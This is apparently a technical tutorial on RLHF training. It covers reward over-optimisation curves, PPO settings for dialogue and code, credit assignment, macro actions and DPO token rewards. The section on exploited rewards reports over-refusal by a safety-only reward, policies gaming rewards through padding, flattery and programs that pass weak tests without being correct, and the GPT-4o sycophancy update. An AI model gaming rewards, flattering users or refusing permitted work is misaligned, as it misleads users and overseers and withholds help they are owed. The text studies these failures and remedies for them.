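The penalty limits how much the policy changes the probabilities of responses, regardless of what kind of change it is. Suppose the SFT model ends one summary in ten with a question. A policy that always ends with a question, but keeps the relative probabilities of those summaries the same, has a KL divergence from the SFT model of $\log 10$, or 2.3. With $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty is 0.23 points, so training favours the habit if it raises the average reward by more than that. Another policy could have the same divergence because of changes in wording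 that barely affect quality.

The right strength for the penalty depends on how far the developer can trust the reward. A strong penalty limits how much the policy can improve from a reliable reward, but when the reward is unreliable, a weak penalty lets the policy learn to produce responses that the reward overrates.

### Over-optimisation curves

Stiennon and colleagues trained summarisation policies with PPO, using different values of $\beta$ and an early version of their reward model. Labellers compared the policies' summaries with human-written ones. A little optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, the labellers' ratings fell below the reward model's predictions, and eventually the two were negatively correlated. Summaries from a policy with a KL divergence of 250 were long, poor and full of quirks, although they still gave the gist of the post.

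Measuring such a curve precisely takes a lot of human labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses to general instructions, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these pairs. They optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score, using both PPO, mostly without a KL penalty, and *best-of-n* sampling. Best-of-n sampling generates $n$ responses from the policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its KL divergence from the original policy is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 5.9 for $n = 1{,}000$.

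Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that these formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\mathrm{PPO}} = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

Here $a$ describes the early gain and $b$ describes how quickly it fades, and each method has its own values. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = a/(2b)$ and falls back to its starting level at twice that distance. The PPO curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and falls back to its starting level at 2.7 times that distance. A developer who goes 50 percent past the peak distance would keep 75 percent of the best gain with best-of-n and 89 percent with PPO. The best-of-n formula, which the team chose using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, also held at $n = 60{,}000$. The PPO formula probably fails close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite.

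Random error in the proxy cannot easily explain the fall. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, and the gold score is also normally distributed, then a one-point rise in the proxy score brings an expected rise in the gold score of

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

If the true reward and the proxy's error have equal variances, on average half of each point gained in proxy reward is a real improvement. This kind of error makes the gain smaller than it looks but never turns it into a loss. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true reward mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

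Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons reduced over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance. The gold score rose less for a 6-billion-parameter policy than for a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but it peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both.

When Gao and colleagues added a KL penalty to PPO, the policy reached a higher proxy score at a given divergence but no measurably higher gold score. The penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, although they warn that this may depend on the other settings. PPO needed a much larger divergence than best-of-n to improve by the same amount, so a divergence limit that is safe for one method may be wrong for the other.

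These curves don't account for mistakes in the standard itself. Real labellers sometimes choose a response that only appears to be what they want, and a policy can exploit these mistakes even if the reward model predicts the labellers' choices perfectly.

The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) cites work from 2024 that found the same rise and fall with DPO-type methods.

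### How much change the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues derived one for a simplified case, in which the true quality of responses is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the developer has $M$ comparisons and allows a KL divergence of $K$, no policy can raise average quality by more than

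$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the chance that any given response is a possible answer to a given prompt. The first limit applies because a policy that stays close to its starting point cannot select very strongly among responses. With $K = 2$ the gain is at most $2\sigma$, and doubling it requires $K = 8$. The second limit applies because the comparisons provide information about only so many relevant responses. With 10,000 comparisons and $p = 0.01$, the logarithm is 5.3, and a KL divergence above that cannot raise the bound. Doubling the number of comparisons raises the useful divergence by only about 0.7.

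To test the rule, they used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, much more slowly than with $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fitted about equally well. Each prompt supplied 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest a thousand. Some of the benefit may come from more varied prompts rather than more comparisons. They selected or reweighted existing responses and did not train policies, so it is too early to use the formula to set $K$ for a PPO run.

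### PPO settings for dialogue and code

Xu and colleagues started from a basic version of PPO with a batch size of 64 and added three changes one after another:

- **Normalised advantages.** They rescale the advantages in each batch to a common range, so that a few large rewards do not cause an outsized update.
- **Larger batches.** Their default was 512 responses.
- **A slowly updated reference model.** After each update, the reference model moves a small step towards the current policy instead of staying frozen.

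The dialogue policy started from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and the code policies from the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama. The APPS columns give pass@5 in percent.

| Training | HH-RLHF reward score | APPS introductory | APPS interview | APPS competition | CodeContests pass@10 | CodeContests pass@1k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.532 | 38.6 | 10.1 | 3.9 | 0.9 | 12.0 |
| Basic PPO | 0.706 | 18.0 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 4.3 | 7.7 |
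| + normalised advantages | 0.716 | 38.1 | 11.4 | 4.6 | 6.8 | 15.4 |
| + larger batches | 0.716 | 42.3 | 14.6 | 7.5 | 5.1 | 19.6 |
| + updated reference model | 0.718 | 44.4 | 18.0 | 9.1 | 6.8 | 21.4 |

The rise of 0.012 in the reward model's score and the rise of 26.4 percentage points in problems solved are in different units, so comparing each result with the SFT model is more informative than comparing the two rises directly. For dialogue, basic PPO already achieved 94 percent of the final improvement over the SFT model. On APPS, basic PPO solved less than half as many introductory problems as the SFT model, and the three changes raised the share solved to about 6 points above the SFT model's.

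In Xu and colleagues' table, normalising advantages gave the largest gain in every code column, although they say that larger batches helped most. On introductory problems, normalising advantages only brought PPO back to about the SFT model's level, and the other two changes raised it above that level. Because they added the changes in a fixed order, the table cannot show what each would do alone.

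Code is probably more sensitive partly because successes are rare. A reward model gives every chat reply a graded score, whereas a program here earned nothing unless it passed every test. The SFT model's pass@5 implies that about 0.8 percent of its programs for competition problems pass. At that rate, a batch of 64 such programs contains no success 60 percent of the time, compared with less than 2 percent for a batch of 512. The value function has little to learn from in a batch without successes, and a single lucky program can dominate the next batch.

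Programs are also more fragile than chat replies, since one wrong variable name can make a program fail every test. The policy may also need to move further from the SFT model to solve hard problems than to improve its manner in conversation. Xu and colleagues give a similar reason for updating the reference model, since a frozen one can keep the policy too close to where it started. But updating the reference also weakens the limit on total drift, so it is safer when the reward comes from thorough tests than when it is learned.

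The runs differed in more than the task. The code model was about five times as large and trained for 16 passes over the prompts, compared with 5 for dialogue.

Xu and colleagues also varied the penalty coefficient, this time using the 13-billion-parameter Code Llama for APPS:

| $\beta$ | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF reward score | 0.705 | 0.720 | 0.718 | 0.629 |
| APPS, average pass@5 (%) | 13.0 | 14.1 | 15.1 | 14.9 |

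Removing the penalty did more harm on APPS than in dialogue, which seems surprising at first because tests are the more reliable reward. On APPS, PPO without the penalty was barely better than SFT. In dialogue, the policy did nearly as well without a penalty, and a strong penalty roughly halved its improvement.

The penalty's second purpose, keeping the policy's outputs varied, may explain the result for code. PPO can learn a new solution only after the policy has generated it. In the CodeContests columns, basic PPO solved more problems than SFT within 10 attempts but fewer within 1,000, as would happen if the policy kept repeating a few approaches.

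The dialogue scores are weak evidence that dialogue training doesn't need the penalty. They come from another reward model, which may share the biases of the one used in training. Xu and colleagues also kept the checkpoint (saved version of the policy) with the best validation score, which is a form of early stopping.

### How an exploited reward shows itself

**Dialogue.** Chat policies tend to become wordy or flattering. Gao and colleagues mention other experiments in which optimised policies wrote very long answers even when people would have preferred short ones.

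The best-known case of flattery is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

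For example, suppose an honest reply scores 1.0 on the main reward and 0.2 on predicted user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings count half as much as the main reward, the honest reply has the higher total (1.10 against 1.05). If they count equally, the flattering reply does (1.5 against 1.2), although neither reward model has changed.

Before the launch, automatic evaluations looked good, and the few users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch evaluation for sycophancy and went ahead. It finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April. OpenAI published no figure for how much more sycophantic the model had become. It had also changed several other things at the same time, including the use of memory and fresher data, so we can't tell from this case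 how much the ratings contributed to the sycophancy.

Xu and colleagues measured a different fault, in which the policy refuses too often. They first removed pairs from SafeRLHF in which both responses were unsafe, and PPO produced a policy that scored +5.88 for helpfulness, with 92.6 percent of its responses safe. They then also removed pairs in which both responses were safe, so the reward model learned only about safety from the remaining pairs. Because refusing is always safe, the new policy often declined to answer. Its safety rate rose to 94.9 percent, but its helpfulness score fell to −8.04.

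Stiennon and colleagues asked people to improve summaries, then checked whether their reward model preferred the edited versions. When an edit made the summary longer, the 6.7-billion-parameter model preferred it 89 percent of the time, the same as human judges. When an edit made it shorter, the model preferred it only 66 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for people (the paper's main text gives 62.6 and 76.4 percent). A policy can exploit this gap by adding words.

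It can also add things that are not in the post. Many Reddit posts ask for advice, so a summary that ends with a question is often accurate. The researchers added "What should I do?" to summaries from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories rather than ask for advice. The smaller reward model, with 1.3 billion parameters, scored the version with the added question higher 66 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for the larger model. But the larger model scored a post's title written twice higher than the title written once 42 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for the smaller model.

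When code is rewarded for passing tests, the danger is that a program will pass them without solving the problem. Xu and colleagues call their test feedback nearly perfect, but CodeRL's comparison of example tests with hidden tests suggested that wrong programs can pass a weak set. A program that handles only ordinary inputs is often easier to write than a full solution.

Suppose that, for one problem, 1 percent of the SFT model's programs are correct, 2 percent are wrong but pass the tests, and the rest fail. The best policy under the RLHF objective multiplies the probability of every passing program by the same factor, because they all receive the same reward. Its pass rate can therefore reach nearly 100 percent while only a third of its programs are correct. Changing $\beta$ does not alter the ratio of correct programs to wrong ones that pass. Training still helps in this example, raising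 the share of correct programs from 1 percent to 33 percent. The greater risk is that a shortcut learned on one problem spreads to others that the policy used to solve properly.

A learned reward for code has similar weaknesses. The 2026 results for CodeScaler and Themis-RM showed that machine-written tests can make such a reward less useful, and that disguised errors can mislead even a large reward model. They show how exploitable a reward is, but not how often a trained policy exploits it.

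### Remedies and their costs

**Length control.** The simplest way to control length is to cap it. Stiennon and colleagues kept only posts whose human-written summaries had 24 to 48 tokens, but even within this range their policies learned to write longer summaries. Adjusting for length lowered the policies' win rates against human-written summaries by about 5 percentage points, but most of the improvement remained. A developer can also subtract a penalty from the reward for each token. If the penalty is too large, it removes useful content, because people sometimes have good reasons to prefer longer text. For summaries of news articles from the largest preference-trained policy, each extra 100 characters was associated with a quality rating 0.87 points higher on a seven-point scale.

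**Early stopping** saves compute, and in Gao and colleagues' experiments it worked as well as a KL penalty. It is hard to know when to stop, because the training reward keeps rising after quality has begun to fall. For dialogue and summaries, people have to compare outputs from several checkpoints. For code, a developer can run stronger tests on a small set of validation problems.

A developer can train in rounds, each time collecting new comparisons of the policy's latest responses and retraining the reward model on them. Gao and colleagues calculate that covering a distance $d$ in $k$ rounds would add $b\,d \log k$ to the final gold score. At the distance where a single PPO run peaks, four rounds would give about 2.4 times the gain of one. They did not test this prediction, which assumes that each new reward model is as good on the new responses as the first was on the old ones.

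A developer can train several reward models and use the lowest of their scores, or their average minus a penalty for disagreement, so that a response has to score well with all of them. Aouad and colleagues cite studies of this approach, including one from 2023 whose title reports that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". If all the models learned from labels that favour length, they will all give padded answers high scores. Scoring with five models also takes about five times as much compute as scoring with one.

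For code, a developer can leave some tests out of the reward and use these hidden tests only to check the policy. Suppose a problem has ten tests, and each has an independent 30 percent chance of catching a particular wrong program. With all ten in the reward, the program passes 2.8 percent of the time. With only seven, it passes 8.2 percent of the time, but the three hidden tests catch about two thirds of those cases. Real tests overlap, so the hidden ones would probably catch fewer. Where good tests are scarce, it may be better to keep them all in the reward and write extra ones only for the validation problems. A widening gap between the policy's results on the reward tests and the hidden tests would be a reason to stop training.

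## Dividing one reward among many tokens

The reward usually covers a whole response, but training changes the probabilities of individual tokens. If a 200-token program fails a test because of one wrong operator, the other 199 tokens may have been fine, and the test result doesn't show which token caused the failure. The problem of working out how much each token contributed to the reward is called *credit assignment*.

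### One decision or many

We can treat a policy's response to a prompt as a single decision or as a sequence of decisions. In the first case, the policy picks one complete response from all possible responses and gets a reward for it. Reinforcement learning researchers call this a *contextual bandit*, after the slot machine. In the second case, called a *Markov decision process*, the policy makes a decision at every token. The *state* is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the *action* is the next token, which is then added to the text.

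A response has the same probability and the same total reward whether we treat it as one decision or as one decision per token. If it is one decision, a high reward makes the whole response more probable, whereas training with one decision per token can make some of its tokens more probable and others less.

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, point out that standard RLHF mixes the two. The reward model learns from comparisons of complete responses, while PPO has a value function and updates for every token. To connect them, developers attach the reward model's score $R(x,y)$ to the last token, $T$. The only reward before that is the KL cost, which splits naturally into one term per token:

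$$r_t = \begin{cases} -\beta \log \dfrac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} & \text{if } t < T \\[2ex] R(x,y) - \beta \log \dfrac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} & \text{if } t = T \end{cases}$$

The KL terms contain no information about which tokens made the response good.

### From one score to many advantages

The value function has to fill this gap. Write $V(s_t)$ for its prediction of the reward still to come from state $s_t$. If the prediction rises after the policy adds a token, the token probably helped. The change, plus any reward received at that step, is

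$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

The factor $\gamma$ can reduce the value of later rewards. Developers usually set it to 1 for language models, so that a long response isn't penalised relative to a short one, as *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs* (2025) explains. Nothing is left to predict after the last token, so the final $\delta$ is the difference between the actual reward and the last prediction.

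In the earlier programming task, a function must check whether a number is one less than twice its reverse. Suppose the policy has stored the reverse as `rev` and needs to write `2 * rev - 1`, but writes `2 * rev + 1`. The program fails its tests and gets a reward of 0. The table leaves out the KL penalty and treats `2 *` as one token.

| Token | Predicted chance of passing, before the token | $\delta$ | Advantage with $\lambda = 0.95$ | Actual reward minus prediction |
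|---|---|---|---|---|
| `2 *` | 0.4 | +0.1 | −0.34 | −0.4 |
| `rev` | 0.5 | +0.1 | −0.47 | −0.5 |
| `+` | 0.6 | −0.5 | −0.60 | −0.6 |
| `1` | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.10 | −0.1 |

The plus sign is the error, and it gets most of the blame in the $\delta$ column, but only because the prediction fell when the plus sign appeared. If the prediction had stayed at 0.6 until the tests ran, the plus sign would have had a $\delta$ of 0 and the harmless `1` would have had −0.6.

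The estimate in the last column doesn't depend on the later predictions, but it penalises the correct tokens `2 *` and `rev` for a later mistake. This averages out over many samples, because other programs with the same beginning pass. According to *TPPO* (2026), $\delta$ equals a token's true advantage if the value function is exact, and the estimate in the last column equals the change in value on average. Its practical problem is noise, since a batch may contain only a few programs with the same beginning.

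*Generalised advantage estimation* (GAE) is a compromise between the two. With $\gamma = 1$, it is

$$A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

Setting $\lambda$ to 0 gives the $\delta$ column and setting it to 1 gives the last column. A lower $\lambda$ reduces noise but makes the estimate depend more on the value function. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes 0.95 as a common default for language models.

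Powers of 0.95 shrink quickly, so the final $\delta$, the only one that contains the actual score, reaches a token 100 steps earlier with a weight of $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.006. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) argues that early tokens in long chains of reasoning therefore receive practically none of the reward. It proposes computing the value function's training targets with $\lambda = 1$, so that the final reward counts in full at every position.

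A good value function partly makes up for this loss. In the example, the prediction fell from 0.6 to 0.1 at the plus sign, so most of the negative signal reached the tokens just before it through that drop, and the final $\delta$ added only another −0.1. The decay is most harmful when the value function is poor, for instance early in training, or when a half-written program gives little sign of whether it will work.

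### Macro actions

In *MA-RLHF*, Chai, Sun and colleagues (2024) tried to shorten the distance between tokens and the reward by treating a run of several tokens, a *macro action*, as one decision. With five tokens per run, 100 tokens make 20 decisions, and the final $\delta$ has a weight of $0.95^{20}$, or 0.36.

The policy still generates one token at a time. The training program then cuts the finished response into runs of consecutive tokens and averages the value function's outputs within each run. It applies GAE to the runs and gives every token in a run the same advantage. This is ordinary PPO if each run is one token long, and it treats the whole response as one decision if a single run covers it.

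The paper's formula for PPO clips the change in the probability of a whole run, but its printed code clips each token separately. If each token in a ten-token run becomes 2 percent more probable, the run becomes 22 percent more probable, which exceeds the usual limit of 20 percent even though each token is well within it. Anyone who reimplements the method from the formula may therefore get an algorithm that limits updates more tightly than the printed code does.

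Macro actions should matter more for some tasks than others because their responses differ in length. The next table gives the average lengths that Chai and colleagues counted for the chosen summaries and replies and for the APPS solutions. The other columns give the weight the final $\delta$ would have at the first token of a response of that length, with $\lambda = 0.95$.

| Task | Average tokens | Single tokens | Runs of 5 | Runs of 10 |
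|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries (TL;DR) | 35 | 0.17 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Dialogue (HH-RLHF) | 83 | 0.015 | 0.44 | 0.66 |
| Code (APPS) | 203 | 0.00003 | 0.13 | 0.36 |

If distance were the whole problem, code would gain the most from macro actions and summaries the least.

**Summaries and dialogue.** Chai and colleagues trained the 2-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Gemma, Google's family of open models. They compared ordinary PPO with a version that used runs of five tokens. GPT-4o and human annotators judged the two policies' responses to 50 prompts per task.

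| Task | Model size | Reward score, PPO | Reward score, macro actions | Macro actions' win rate, GPT-4o (%) | Macro actions' win rate, people (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 2 billion | 0.84 | 1.41 | 78 | 74 |
| | 7 billion | 1.90 | 2.47 | 86 | 69 |
| HH-RLHF | 2 billion | 1.31 | 1.55 | 58 | 52 |
| | 7 billion | 1.05 | 1.24 | 72 | 56 |

The evidence is strong for summaries. For dialogue, 50 prompts are too few to show that a human win rate of 52 or 56 percent reflects a real preference, unless many of the other verdicts were ties. GPT-4o rated the dialogue results more favourably than people did, and its judgments of individual summaries often differed from theirs.

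Macro actions also sped up training. On TL;DR, the smaller policy needed 1,700 updates to reach a reward score that took ordinary PPO 3,700. On HH-RLHF, the two policy sizes needed 3,100 and 2,600 updates, compared with 5,100 and 5,400 for ordinary PPO. A 27-billion-parameter Gemma and a 3-billion-parameter Llama also got higher reward scores on TL;DR with macro actions.

Training the 7-billion-parameter summariser with macro actions was unstable at a KL coefficient of 0.05 and steadier at 0.01. If ordinary PPO kept the higher coefficient, some of the gain in reward score may come from the weaker penalty rather than from macro actions.

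Chai and colleagues also express the improvements in reward score as percentages: 68 and 30 percent for the two summarisers, and 18 percent for both dialogue policies. These percentages are misleading because a reward model's zero point is arbitrary. Both summarisers gained 0.57 points, but the smaller one's percentage gain is more than twice as large because its score started lower. Adding 1 to every score would reduce the 68 percent to 31 without changing the summaries. Percentage gains make even less sense for their question-answering dataset, which has scores below zero.

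Using points instead of percentages solves this problem within one reward model, but not across tasks. The summary and dialogue scores come from different reward models, trained on different labels. The size of a point depends partly on how consistent those labels were, because a reward model's scores can only be far apart if people reliably prefer one response to another. The gains of 0.57 for summaries and 0.24 for dialogue are therefore in different units, and neither can be compared with a gain in the share of programs that pass their tests.

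Chai and colleagues also tried runs of 3 tokens, 10 tokens and the whole response. Every length beat ordinary PPO on reward score. Whole-response runs were best for summaries, and runs of 10 tokens were best for dialogue. But when GPT-4o rated the summaries for qualities such as relevance, coherence and consistency, runs of 5 tokens gave the best balance.

The paper's sample outputs include summaries of a post about an overweight ten-year-old cat. The owner has a second cat, a year younger, that eats the same food and has a normal weight. The whole-response policy's summary is a hurried list that contradicts itself, giving the second cat the "same age and weight as her" and then a "completely normal weight". The five-token policy got both the age and weight right. This is only one example, but it fits the ratings, and the run length with the highest reward score may not produce the best summaries.

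The position of the cuts mattered less. Cutting at grammatical boundaries instead of after every five tokens left the win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, at 78 percent for summaries and raised it from 58 to 62 percent for dialogue, a difference of two prompts out of 50.

**Code.** For APPS, the policies were versions of CodeGemma with 2 and 7 billion parameters, and each run was ten tokens long. The reward was −1 for a program that didn't compile, −0.6 for one that crashed, and −0.3 plus 1.3 times the share of tests passed for any other program. A program that passed six tests out of ten would earn 0.48. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

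| Model size | Difficulty | pass@1, PPO | pass@1, macro actions | pass@5, PPO | pass@5, macro actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | Introductory | 15.3 | 16.6 | 17.3 | 18.3 |
| | Interview | 2.8 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| | Competition | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| | All | 4.9 | 5.5 | 6.3 | 6.6 |
| 7 billion | Introductory | 20.9 | 26.7 | 23.3 | 30.3 |
| | Interview | 4.3 | 6.2 | 6.6 | 8.4 |
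| | Competition | 1.2 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| | All | 7.0 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 11.7 |

The larger model solved about a third more problems, while the smaller one hardly benefited. Splitting programs at syntax boundaries instead of every ten tokens raised the smaller model's overall pass@1 from 5.45 to 5.56 percent.

However, the PPO baseline for code may have been weak, because its batch size was 16. Xu and colleagues had found that raising the batch size, even from 64, considerably improved PPO on APPS. Giving ten tokens a common advantage and using a larger batch both reduce noise, so a developer who already uses batches of 512 might gain less from macro actions.

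**Why macro actions help.** Distance alone doesn't explain the results. Summaries are the shortest responses, yet the win rates were higher for them than for dialogue. Chai and colleagues also tried RLOO, which, like GRPO, compares the rewards of several responses to the same prompt (four in this case) and has no value function. It also treats each response as a single decision, so it has no decay. Removing the distance was evidently not enough by itself, because with the 2-billion-parameter summariser RLOO scored 0.81, about the same as ordinary PPO and far below PPO with macro actions.

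Less noisy advantages are another possible explanation, and the advantages were smaller during training with macro actions. Chai and colleagues kept $\lambda$ at 0.95 throughout, so ordinary PPO with $\lambda = 1$ would be a useful control, because it removes the decay without grouping any tokens.

### The token rewards inside DPO

The derivation of DPO treats a response as one decision. But the log-ratio of a response is a sum over its tokens, so a DPO policy also implies a reward for each token:

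$$\hat r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

In their 2024 paper, Rafailov and colleagues connect this quantity to advantages. Suppose each token had a true reward $r_t$, and $\pi^*$ were the best policy under the KL-penalised objective, with value function $V^*$. Then

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} = r_t + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$$

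The right-hand side has the same form as $\delta_t$ in PPO, so the log-ratio of a token under the ideal policy is its advantage. When we sum these over a response, each intermediate $V^*$ is added once and subtracted once, so the only $V^*$ left is the value of the prompt. This cancels between the two responses in a pair, just as $Z(x)$ did.

In principle, DPO can therefore learn which tokens matter without a value function. But a preference pair only indicates which response should have the higher total reward, and many ways of dividing that total among tokens fit the same pair. The policy has to learn the right division from patterns across many pairs.

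Rafailov and colleagues checked this on summaries, using a 2.8-billion-parameter policy trained with DPO on TL;DR. In one example, the post's author had been offered $38,000 for an entry-level job and wondered whether to negotiate. The researchers took a correct summary and changed the offer to $250,000 and the job to a management position. The implicit rewards singled out the two errors and stayed about the same for the other tokens. This is encouraging, but the researchers present it as a qualitative observation and did not measure how often it happens.

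They also used the policy's probabilities to search for better summaries by extending several promising beginnings in parallel and keeping the most probable. With five beginnings, the win rate against the dataset's preferred summaries rose by 10 to 15 percent. With more, the summaries became very long and the win rate fell, a sign of over-optimisation.

A token can have a negative implicit reward without being wrong. At any point in the text, the average of $\hat r_t$ over next tokens sampled from the reference model is $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, which is never positive, so ordinary tokens will often score below zero. Comparing two versions of a text, as Rafailov and colleagues did, is safer. The ranking of tokens by implicit reward also changes during training. *Se-DPO* (2026) reports limited overlap between the top fifth of tokens at earlier checkpoints and the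 top fifth at the end.

The sum over tokens has another consequence, which is easiest to see with code. Suppose this is the chosen program:

```python
def check(n):
    rev = int(str(n)[::-1])
    return n == 2 * rev - 1
```

The rejected program is identical except that it lacks `[::-1]`, so it never reverses the number. After some training, the log-ratios might be as follows:

| Part of the program | Chosen | Rejected | Difference |
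|---|---|---|---|
| Everything before the first difference | +0.3 | +0.3 | 0 |
| Rest of the second line | +1.0 | −1.5 | 2.5 |
| Last line | +0.2 | −0.6 | 0.8 |
| Total | +1.5 | −1.8 | 3.3 |

With $\beta = 0.1$, the DPO margin is 0.33. The shared beginning contributes nothing to it, because the same tokens follow the same text in both programs, so their log-ratios cancel however the policy changes. If both programs started with a hopeless approach, this pair would give DPO no direct signal to avoid it. PPO could learn to avoid it, because it compares the reward with what the value function predicted at the start.

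The last line is also the same in both programs, but its terms don't cancel because the text before it differs. DPO can therefore widen the margin by making this correct line less probable after the faulty one, even though the error came earlier.

How much cancels depends on where the responses first differ. Two programs from the same model may share a long opening, which cancels. But if only one starts with a comment, nothing cancels, even if the rest of the code is identical. Two chat replies often differ within the first few words, so little cancels.

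### Feedback on parts of a response

All of these methods infer each token's contribution from a judgement of the whole response. Developers can also collect judgements of its parts.

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) had people mark errors directly in answers to questions. The questions came with passages to answer from, so annotators could check each statement against a source, as with summaries. They marked three kinds of error: irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text; false or unverifiable text; and missing information. Annotators often disagreed about where an error began and ended, but agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence contained a false claim. Wu and colleagues therefore scored factual accuracy for each sentence, relevance for each part of a sentence (divided at commas and semicolons) and completeness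 once per answer.

A separate reward model was trained to detect each kind of error. During PPO, each part of an answer receives its reward at the end of that part. For example, a sentence receives +0.5 if the factual-error model detects no error in it and −0.5 if it does, so one answer can receive both positive and negative rewards.

For comparison, the same annotators chose between pairs of whole answers, which took about as long per question as marking errors. On 200 test questions, people slightly favoured the policy trained on marked errors over the one trained on whole-answer preferences, judging it better overall in 30.5 percent of cases and worse in 24.5 percent, with ties in the rest. It also made fewer factual errors and fewer relevance errors. Some of the benefit may come from better reward models rather than better placement of the reward. The completeness model picked the right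 answer in 70.9 percent of pairs, compared with 57.2 percent for the whole-answer preference model.

Another experiment in the paper better isolates the effect of reward placement. It trained GPT-2, an old OpenAI model, to continue web text without toxic language. An existing toxicity classifier supplied the reward, either once at the end or after every sentence, as the change in toxicity since the previous sentence. These changes add up to the same total as the single reward, apart from a constant, so the only real difference is when the reward arrives. Average toxicity, measured on the worst of four samples, was 0.130 with the single reward and 0.081 with the divided one. The divided reward also made the texts more fluent, but it requires one call to the classifier per sentence.

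Rewarding each correct sentence can encourage long answers, because every additional one earns another reward. When Wu and colleagues removed the relevance model, the average answer grew from 102 to 179 tokens, largely because the policy copied text from the passages.

**By sentence, without new labels.** Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S2T-RLHF*, divide the score of an ordinary reward model. They argue that finer division is not always better. People judge claims and sentences, and their judgements are noisy, so a method that assigns exact credit to every token may amplify the noise. They use sentences as an intermediate step:

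1. The system replaces each sentence with several variants and records how much the reward model's score changes.
2. From these changes it estimates each sentence's influence, and then splits the total score with a rule based on Nash bargaining. This rule from game theory maximises the product of the parties' gains, which prevents any sentence from ending up with almost nothing.
3. A small network divides each sentence's share among its tokens, with weights that add up to 1.

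If a reply scores 2 and its first sentence gets half of that, which is 1, a token with a weight of 0.3 in that sentence receives 0.3. The token rewards always add up to the reply's score.

Chen and colleagues report more stable training and "competitive" preference results, so they claim better reliability but not better answers. Their method always assigns sentences positive shares of the reward, so a false sentence in a reply with a positive score still gets positive credit, though perhaps less than the others, whereas human error labels can give it a negative reward. The method also needs extra reward model calls for every variant of every sentence, and has little to divide in a TL;DR summary of two or three sentences.

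**By function.** Code has no sentences, and individual lines are often too small to judge. *FunPRM* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) instructs a model to organise its program into functions, with the main one first, and then scores the program after each function. To get training labels, it has a model complete each partial program several times and calculates the share of completions that pass the tests. This share estimates the chance of success from that point, as PPO's value function does.

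Such estimates are noisy. If the true chance is 50 percent, the share among eight completions will typically be off by about 18 percentage points. Test results for finished programs are much more reliable, so Zhang and colleagues use them to correct the partial scores. They give each partial score an adjustable correction, train the scoring model for one step on the corrected scores, and check its predictions for finished programs against the test results. They then adjust the corrections in the direction that would have made those predictions more accurate.

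The scoring model then averages its scores for the parts of each program and picks the best of eight candidates. On 131 problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent contest problems, this raised the success rate of OpenAI's o4-mini from 77.1 to 80.9 percent. Selection by a model that scored only finished programs gave 79.4 percent. Leaving out the division into functions gave 80.1 percent, and leaving out the correction gave 80.2. One problem makes a difference of almost 0.8 points, so leaving out either step lost about one problem. The benefit was clearer with the older and weaker DeepSeek-Coder-33B on a larger set of 454 problems. Its success rate was 18.0 percent without selection, 18.7 with scores for finished programs and 21.4 with FunPRM.

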